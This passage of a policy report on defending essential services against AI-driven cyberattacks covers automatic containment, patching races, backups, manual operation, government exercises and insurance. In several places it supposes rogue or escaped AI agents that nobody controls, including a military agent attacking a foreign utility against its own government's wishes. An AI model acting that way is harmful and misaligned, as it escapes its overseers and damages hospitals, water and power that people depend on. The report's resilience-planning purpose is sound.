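Automatic containment should reduce data theft and the spread of wipers most, because both require the intruder to keep moving through the network. It can also cause outages. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 connected devices and its software wrongly isolates any given device once in 10,000 days. It will cut off a healthy device every two days on average. Isolating a booking computer would cause little trouble, but isolating the system that delivers blood test results could harm patients.

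An attacker might also set off the alarms deliberately so that the victim's defences shut down the victim's own services. Industrial sites need particular care because isolating a controller may leave a pump running while operators can no longer see what it is doing. A precautionary shutdown can also cause most of the harm, as it did at Colonial Pipeline.

The best approach is to decide in advance what defensive software may do to each system. CISA recommends containment actions that managers have approved and tested beforehand, with named people authorised to carry them out. An organisation could let software isolate any office computer instantly but require a person's approval before it disconnects an intensive care unit. The FBI similarly wants a human to approve payments. Staff can reconnect a wrongly isolated laptop in minutes, but they may never recover money sent to a thief.

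The FBI listed 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks but told organisations to check them against current activity before blocking any, because cloud companies reassign addresses and the new user may be legitimate.

Organisations outside the victim's network can also disrupt an attack. Cloud companies can close the accounts an agent runs on, banks can freeze its money, and internet providers can block its traffic. These measures matter most against an agent that nobody controls, since it can't keep running without computers. Cloud companies currently check little more than a new customer's payment details in most cases. Stricter checks would lose them some customers and could burden small firms, but they are probably the cheapest way to make it harder for attackers to get large amounts of computing power anonymously.

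Public takedowns have had less success. ARTEX kept spreading after GitHub removed it, and very large flooding attacks became more common after the March 2026 botnet operation. A takedown works best when the attacker depends on one service that authorities can reach, and worst once copies of the software are circulating.

American agencies have also prepared for organisations losing control of their own agents. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, describes ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting such incidents. The practices are voluntary, so they will help most where the operator is already careful. Some researchers have considered shutting down large parts of the internet if an agent spread widely. A shutdown would require cooperation among many countries and companies, and would interrupt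 hospitals, payments and the defenders' own communications.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so the balance depends on which parts of their work AI speeds up. Halstead and Righetti give this assessment for worms:

| Part of the contest | Who gains from AI | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Unclear | Both sides can do it |
| Writing exploits | Attackers | They can strike sooner |
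| Writing patches | Defenders | They can repair sooner |
| Installing patches | Attackers, for up to three months | AI does less to speed this up |
| Checking software before release | Defenders, after 6 to 12 months | Safer versions replace old ones |
| Reacting to a major attack | Defenders, in the longer term | A shock leads people to improve security |

They conclude that a better model probably increases the risk in the first two weeks to three months after its release, unless governments or companies speed up patching. After that, it could raise or lower the risk.

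How well fixing flaws prevents an attack depends largely on whether defenders and attackers find the same ones. Suppose defenders find and fix 60% of the flaws in a program, and attackers find ten. If the attackers' ten are a random selection, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one remains unfixed. If AI leads both sides to the same flaws, the defenders may have fixed all ten. Overlap is more likely when both sides use similar models, but attackers can choose a different model or search differently.

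Frequent model releases could also prolong the short-term danger. The three OpenAI models tested on Zero Energy came out within about four months. If a much better model arrives every three months, the dangerous period after one release will last until the next. Defenders will become safer in the long term only if they remove old flaws faster than new models reveal them and programmers, or their AI tools, add more.

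Attackers will therefore probably keep an advantage over slow organisations for at least the next year or two. The makers of a major browser or phone are in a much better position, because they can check their code before release and install patches on customers' devices automatically. Over a longer period, AI may well make such products very difficult to attack, though it is quite possible that waterworks will become more vulnerable over the same period.

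### Why hospitals and small utilities lag

To patch a patient monitor, hospital staff have to find a time when nobody needs it so they can restart it, and the manufacturer may first have to confirm that the device still works safely with the update. Water companies run controllers for decades, often with software that nobody supports any longer. Replacing equipment that still works is hard to justify to customers who already complain about their bills.

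These organisations also lack staff. A rural utility with one IT employee can't watch its network at night, and may have nobody who can judge whether an AI tool's warning is correct. Free software or early access to a powerful model doesn't solve this if nobody has time to use it. Security companies also have little reason to design products for customers with so little money.

*US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes the FBI's Countershift campaign as a six-step effort to strengthen resilience and simplify reporting. The campaign may help organisations that can follow its advice, but those most at risk also need staff and equipment. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If a specialist cost $100,000 a year, employing one half-time at each system would cost $2.5 billion annually. Sharing one specialist among ten systems would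 cost $500 million, but those specialists would be badly overstretched if agents attacked many of their utilities on the same day.

There is a good case for taxpayers to cover much of this cost. A hospital that spends less on security keeps all the savings, but its patients and neighbouring hospitals bear much of the harm if its security fails. Security rules without funding could make matters worse, because a small hospital might cut nurses to pay for compliance.

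## How could essential services keep running and recover?

An essential service can survive the loss of its computers if staff can run it another way and have clean copies of the software and data to rebuild from. Organisations with both have recovered from severe attacks, though often at high cost. Those without have had to rely on luck, money or, in one case, retired employees. Industrial equipment takes the longest to recover, and fewer people now know how to run it by hand.

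Dubber and Lazar also assume that some attacks will succeed. They want water and energy systems to have local human control as a fallback, along with non-digital copies of vital records, manual signalling systems, and recovery plans that don't depend on the compromised network. They admit that much of this advice is old, and say it hasn't been followed because of cost, complexity and misplaced confidence in digital defences.

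### What a slow recovery costs

Suppose an attack cuts off electricity to a city of a million people. Each person loses $100 a day for the first two days, $150 a day for the rest of the first week, and $250 a day after that, as backup generators run out of fuel and small firms run out of cash. Repairs cost $50 million however long they take. These figures are hypothetical, but the first week's daily losses are close to GovAI's figure of $143 per person.

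| Recovery | Days 1–2 | Days 3–7 | Days 8–20 | Repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full service after two days | $200 million | – | – | $50 million | $250 million |
| Full service after twenty days | $200 million | $750 million | $3,250 million | $50 million | $4,250 million |
| Twenty days, but manual operation halves the losses from day 3 | $200 million | $375 million | $1,625 million | $50 million | $2,250 million |

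The same attack costs 17 times as much if recovery takes ten times as long. This ratio assumes that daily losses grow over time, and it would be about eight if they stayed at $100 a day. Either way, the speed of recovery matters far more than the repair bill. Even a poor manual substitute saves $2 billion.

### Backups that survive the attack

A backup is useful against a wiper only if the wiper can't reach it. Maersk had about 150 servers that controlled who could use which systems, and they continuously copied their data to one another so that any one could replace the others. But as Bekker (2018) explains, this arrangement didn't allow for an attack that erased them all at once. NotPetya erased every one except a server that a power cut had taken offline.

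That luck saved up to four weeks, according to Adam Banks, Maersk's former head of information security, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). (Banks remembers the server as being in Lagos, while Bekker places it in Ghana.) Maersk had other backups, but the index to them was on an infected machine. The company reinstalled its computers in ten days with 10,000 extra people from IBM and Deloitte, but it needed three months to get fully back to normal.

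When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in March 2019, the company refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from a backup that was independent of its main network. Even with the backup, most of the group had to work without its usual computers for six to eight weeks, and the attack cost more than 800 million kroner (about $90 million), according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*.

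An organisation needs working servers and compatible software to restore its data from backups. When criminals attacked the British Library in October 2023, it had secure copies of its digital collections, but the attackers destroyed many of its servers. Much of the library's old software would not run on the new, more secure servers or was no longer supported by its makers. In *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), the library said it expected to finish rebuilding its basic infrastructure in mid-April, almost six months after the attack, and only then to restore its systems and data in stages.

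In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of files belonging to 125,000 officials, and the system that stored them had no backup. A week later, technicians had restored only 110 of the 647 affected government systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. The fire was an accident, but an attacker who erased the same storage would have caused the same loss.

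An organisation can avoid most of these failures by keeping one backup disconnected from the network and regularly practising a full restore onto clean machines. It also needs backups of different ages, because if an agent has been inside a network for 60 days and the oldest backup is 30 days old, every backup may contain the agent's changes.

### Running services by hand

The best-known success is Ukraine's six-hour recovery after a cyberattack caused a blackout in December 2015, when operators returned to manual control. Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, don't regard the recovery as a success for computer security in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, because the operators used skills they had learned from dealing with lightning strikes and broken equipment.

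Water systems can often run manually too. In September 2024, Arkansas City, a small town in Kansas, switched its water treatment plant to manual operation after a cyberattack, and residents kept their supply. This works well at a small plant where staff can reach the valves and test the water themselves. A large network with hundreds of unstaffed pumping stations would need many more people.

Staffing limits how long manual operation can last. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a site around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and sickness. Fifty substations would need about 250 people. A utility might find that many people for a few days by cancelling leave and borrowing staff, but probably not for three months.

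Hospitals usually fall back on paper when their computers fail. Ireland's public health service had to use it widely after a ransomware attack in May 2021. Emergency care continued, but hospitals cancelled many appointments, and staff had trouble getting test results and patients' histories. The criminals handed over a decryption tool within a week, yet full recovery took about four months. An independent review found that the health service had no plan for losing so many systems at once. Paper works much better if a hospital regularly prints essential information, such as each patient's medicines and allergies, while its computers still work.

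Norsk Hydro's plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, carried on almost as normal during the cyberattack on the company because its sales manager, who distrusted the computers, printed out all the orders every Monday. Elsewhere in the group, employees searched wastepaper baskets for customers' details.

A fallback can be electronic if it is independent of the system that failed. After the South Korean fire disabled the national system for reporting infectious diseases, officials took the most urgent reports by telephone and set up commercial online forms for most of the others within a day. The forms captured 3,913 cases, compared with 4,098 in the official records after the system returned. But an attack that also disabled the internet would have made the forms useless.

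Customers also need fallbacks for when a supplier's systems fail. In March 2026 an Iran-backed group wiped thousands of devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, and briefly disabled its electronic ordering. Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive. MedTech Dive reported that Stryker was fully operational again about a month after the attack.

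### Why industrial systems take longer to restore

A company can install the same clean copy of Windows on thousands of office computers. Maersk trained sales staff to help with this so that its technicians could do harder work. But two industrial controllers of the same model may need different settings because they run different pumps. Somebody has to find the right settings for each controller, load them, and check that the equipment responds safely before restarting it.

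The devices are also old and scattered, and replacements can be hard to buy. In Ukraine, the attackers ruined the software in devices that connected substations to the control centre. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025) notes that the electricity companies were still operating substations by hand more than two months later. Lee and Conway say the companies lost their automation for almost a year. The blackout lasted six hours, so the length of the disruption depends on whether one counts only the power cut or also the loss of automation.

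Suppose an attack ruins the controllers at 50 of one utility's substations, and a specialist crew needs two days at each. Five crews would finish in 20 days. If agents did the same damage to ten utilities at once and they had to share the five crews, the work would take 200 days.

Spare equipment helps if it is already nearby. *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, advises operators to decide which spares they need and store them where crews can get them quickly. They should also keep offline, tested copies of the software and settings for every vital device, because a spare controller is not much use without the right settings.

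Waiting until after an attack to buy replacement equipment works better for rich organisations than for poor ones. After a wiper hit about 30,000 of its computers in 2012, the oil company Saudi Aramco reportedly sent staff to factories in Asia to buy hard drives in bulk. A town's water department could not do that. Large transformers are even harder to replace because a new one can take years to arrive, so utilities get more protection for their money by sharing a stock of spares.

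### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to run their own pumps, fans and controls, so they can't restart by themselves after a complete blackout. Grid operators therefore pay some plants to keep "black start" equipment, which lets them start without power from the grid. These plants are often hydroelectric dams, which need little power to start, or gas plants with diesel generators. They supply a nearby power station, which then helps to start others. Operators reconnect customers gradually, because adding too much demand at once can cause another collapse.

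This worked after the accidental Iberian blackout of April 2025, when Spain used hydroelectric plants and its connections to France and Morocco to restore its transmission network in about 16 hours. In Venezuela in March 2019, repeated attempts to restart the grid failed, and parts of the country had no power for about a week. The government blamed an American cyberattack, while many engineers blamed years of poor maintenance.

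A restart after a cyberattack would probably take longer than Spain's, because Spanish operators could trust their control systems and telephones. After an attack, operators might have to check whether an intruder could switch everything off again, while the batteries in substations and phone masts ran down. A black-start plant should therefore have controls that work without any outside network, and crews should have radios that don't depend on the phone system.

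### Paying for food and fuel

Accepting cash may not keep shops open when card payments fail, because an attack can also disable the tills. In July 2021 ransomware spread through a software supplier and disabled the tills at the Swedish supermarket chain Coop. Customers couldn't pay by card or cash, and Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops. It reopened some by letting people scan and pay for goods with a phone app that didn't use the tills.

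In July 2022, a failure at the Canadian phone company Rogers stopped debit payments across the country for much of a day because the debit network depended too heavily on one telecoms supplier. Shops that took cash could still sell to customers who had it.

Offline card payments could replace many normal card payments when shops can't reach the banks. The card and terminal approve a small purchase without contacting the bank, and the money moves when the connection returns. Somebody has to bear the loss if the customer's account is empty. If a million people each spent $50 a day this way for three days and 2% of the money never arrived, the loss would be $3 million, which is small compared with the benefit of keeping food shops open.

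### What governments have prepared

In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate set a target for infrastructure operators to be able to disconnect their vital systems from all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely if necessary. CISA began its own programme in May 2026. The Record's *New CISA initiative aims for critical infrastructure to operate offline during cyberattacks* reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called AI a primary concern behind the programme. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to prepare for isolation lasting "weeks to months".

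Both programmes allow for the possibility that intruders are already inside and that nobody can reliably remove them all. The American one isn't binding, though Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* predicts that companies will find it hard to ignore after an incident. The prediction is plausible, although Crowell & Moring is a law firm and has an interest in making clients worry.

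The Australian Signals Directorate followed in July with more detailed advice in *CI Fortify* (2026), written with other countries' agencies. It advises operators to first agree how much water or power their most important customers, such as hospitals and military bases, need. This makes isolation more practical, because a utility that can't run its whole network by hand may still be able to supply a hospital. The directorate also advises operators to keep printed copies of their isolation plans, and warns that operators will compete for the same contractors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis.

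Isolated systems miss security updates, and staff who bring in data on USB sticks may also bring in malicious software. Three months of isolation is a sensible target for an emergency, but these risks make permanent isolation a poor way to run a utility.

Governments also need to practise making their own decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND developed with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had funded, for a wave of cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards became freely downloadable, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve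 the problem.

The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary series of attacks. They couldn't decide which services to protect first because nobody had assessed how exposed each one was. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

In response to these failures, officials wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, regular reviews of national defences, and government experts who could test AI models independently. They also wanted better access to developers' information, international arrangements that could start quickly, and specific advice for the organisations most at risk instead of general warnings.

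Thresholds are probably the easiest of these to introduce. A government could decide, for example, that ministers will meet if attacks cut off water to 100,000 people for 12 hours or disable ten hospitals in a day. It would still need to use judgement, since an attacker might stay just below the limits. The exercises involved at most 60 people and tested discussion rather than repair work, so they are better evidence of confusion in government than of how long an outage would last.

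In 2026, the think tank CSIS proposed that the United States set up a physical operations centre where civilian agencies, the military and local governments could work together if digital communications failed. CISA coordinates the response to a national cyber emergency but lacks clear authority to order other agencies to act, so CSIS also wants a lead organisation with more power. It recommends more exercises with industry, which owns most of the infrastructure, and free services for sharing information about attacks.

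The operations centre is a good idea because an attack could also disable the email and video calls that responders would otherwise rely on. But it would do little for a utility with nobody to send to a substation. CISA's main national exercise, Cyber Storm, takes place only every two years, which is infrequent given that AI models improve substantially within months.

### Insurance and a public backstop

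Insurance can help a company survive a long recovery, but it may not pay after the worst attacks. Merck's insurers refused to cover its NotPetya losses because the policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2022 and 2023, finding that the exclusion's wording didn't cover such an attack. The remaining insurers settled in 2024.

Insurers have since changed the wording. From March 2023, Lloyd's required specialist cyber policies in its market to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude failures of electricity or internet networks. Insurers have good reason to exclude these events, since one attack could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. As a result, a company may be covered for an ordinary ransomware attack but not for a national disaster.

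The exclusions also depend on who was responsible, which may take months to establish and is harder to settle when the attacker is an autonomous agent. If a military agent escapes and attacks a foreign power company against its own government's wishes, lawyers could argue for years about whether the attack was "state-backed".

A public backstop is a government promise to pay part of the losses above a certain level. The United States created one for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It can cover a cyberattack only if the Treasury certifies it as terrorism, so it may not cover an extortion attempt or damage by an escaped agent. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended a study of whether catastrophic cyberattacks needed a separate federal response.

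Suppose a government backstop pays 80% of insured losses above $10 billion. An attack causes $100 billion in damage, of which 15% is insured, as in the earlier estimate for the CrowdStrike failure. Insured losses are $15 billion, so the government pays $4 billion, or 4% of the total damage. A backstop might persuade insurers to offer more cover, but by itself it would do very little for uninsured suppliers and households.

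Government-backed insurance could encourage companies to spend less on security, because taxpayers would bear part of the loss. The government could reduce this problem by covering only companies with tested offline backups and a practised recovery plan. Emergency loans would reach uninsured firms more directly. The strongest argument for deciding all this in advance is that governments will probably rescue essential companies anyway, and they are unlikely to set good conditions in a hurry.

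### Are fallbacks worth keeping if nobody uses them?

A fallback has to be paid for even if no attack ever comes. Suppose the city in the example spends $20 million a year, or $20 per resident, on spare equipment, backups and training, and this cuts the recovery from twenty days to two. That would save $4 billion in an attack, so the spending is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack is above 0.5% a year. If the preparations made only half the service available from the third day, they would save $2 billion, and the chance would have to be above 1% a year.

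Nobody knows whether the real chance for a particular city is that high, and for many it may not be. But backups and basic manual controls also help after storms, fires and faulty software updates, which are much more common than destructive cyberattacks. That makes them easy to justify, and much easier than a duplicate control room that would be useful only after an extreme attack.

In 2019 Congress approved a small programme to study low-tech protection for the electricity grid, including analogue controls. The idea came from Ukraine's manual recovery, and an earlier version of the bill set aside $10 million for a pilot, according to PubKGroup. S&C Electric's *Grid Innovation* warned that this approach could set the grid back decades. S&C sells grid automation, but its concern is reasonable, because automatic switches restore power after ordinary faults faster than a crew can drive to them.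 Dubber and Lazar want manual control as an extra layer, not a replacement, which answers most of the objection.

The loss of skill is a more serious difficulty. When Norsk Hydro's production stopped in 2019, the company found that it had some machines no current employee had ever run by hand, so retired employees came back to help. That help will become harder to find as fewer people remember how the machines worked before automation. The company concluded that it had removed too many manual controls and should put some back.

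Regular practice is much cheaper than equipment. Training 200 operators for two days a year at $500 a day would cost $200,000, or 1% of the budget in the example. The computers have to be actually disconnected during the exercise to make it realistic. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one may miss something that the others depend on. These tests can interrupt a service, so operators should start with small ones at quiet times.

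Some systems can't be run by hand, however much their operators practice. No crew could balance a grid by manually adjusting thousands of batteries and solar farms, and a modern chemical process may react too quickly for a person to control. In those cases the operator needs either a second, simpler control system that shares no software or network with the first, or a safe way to shut down and enough stored supplies to last until the equipment works again.
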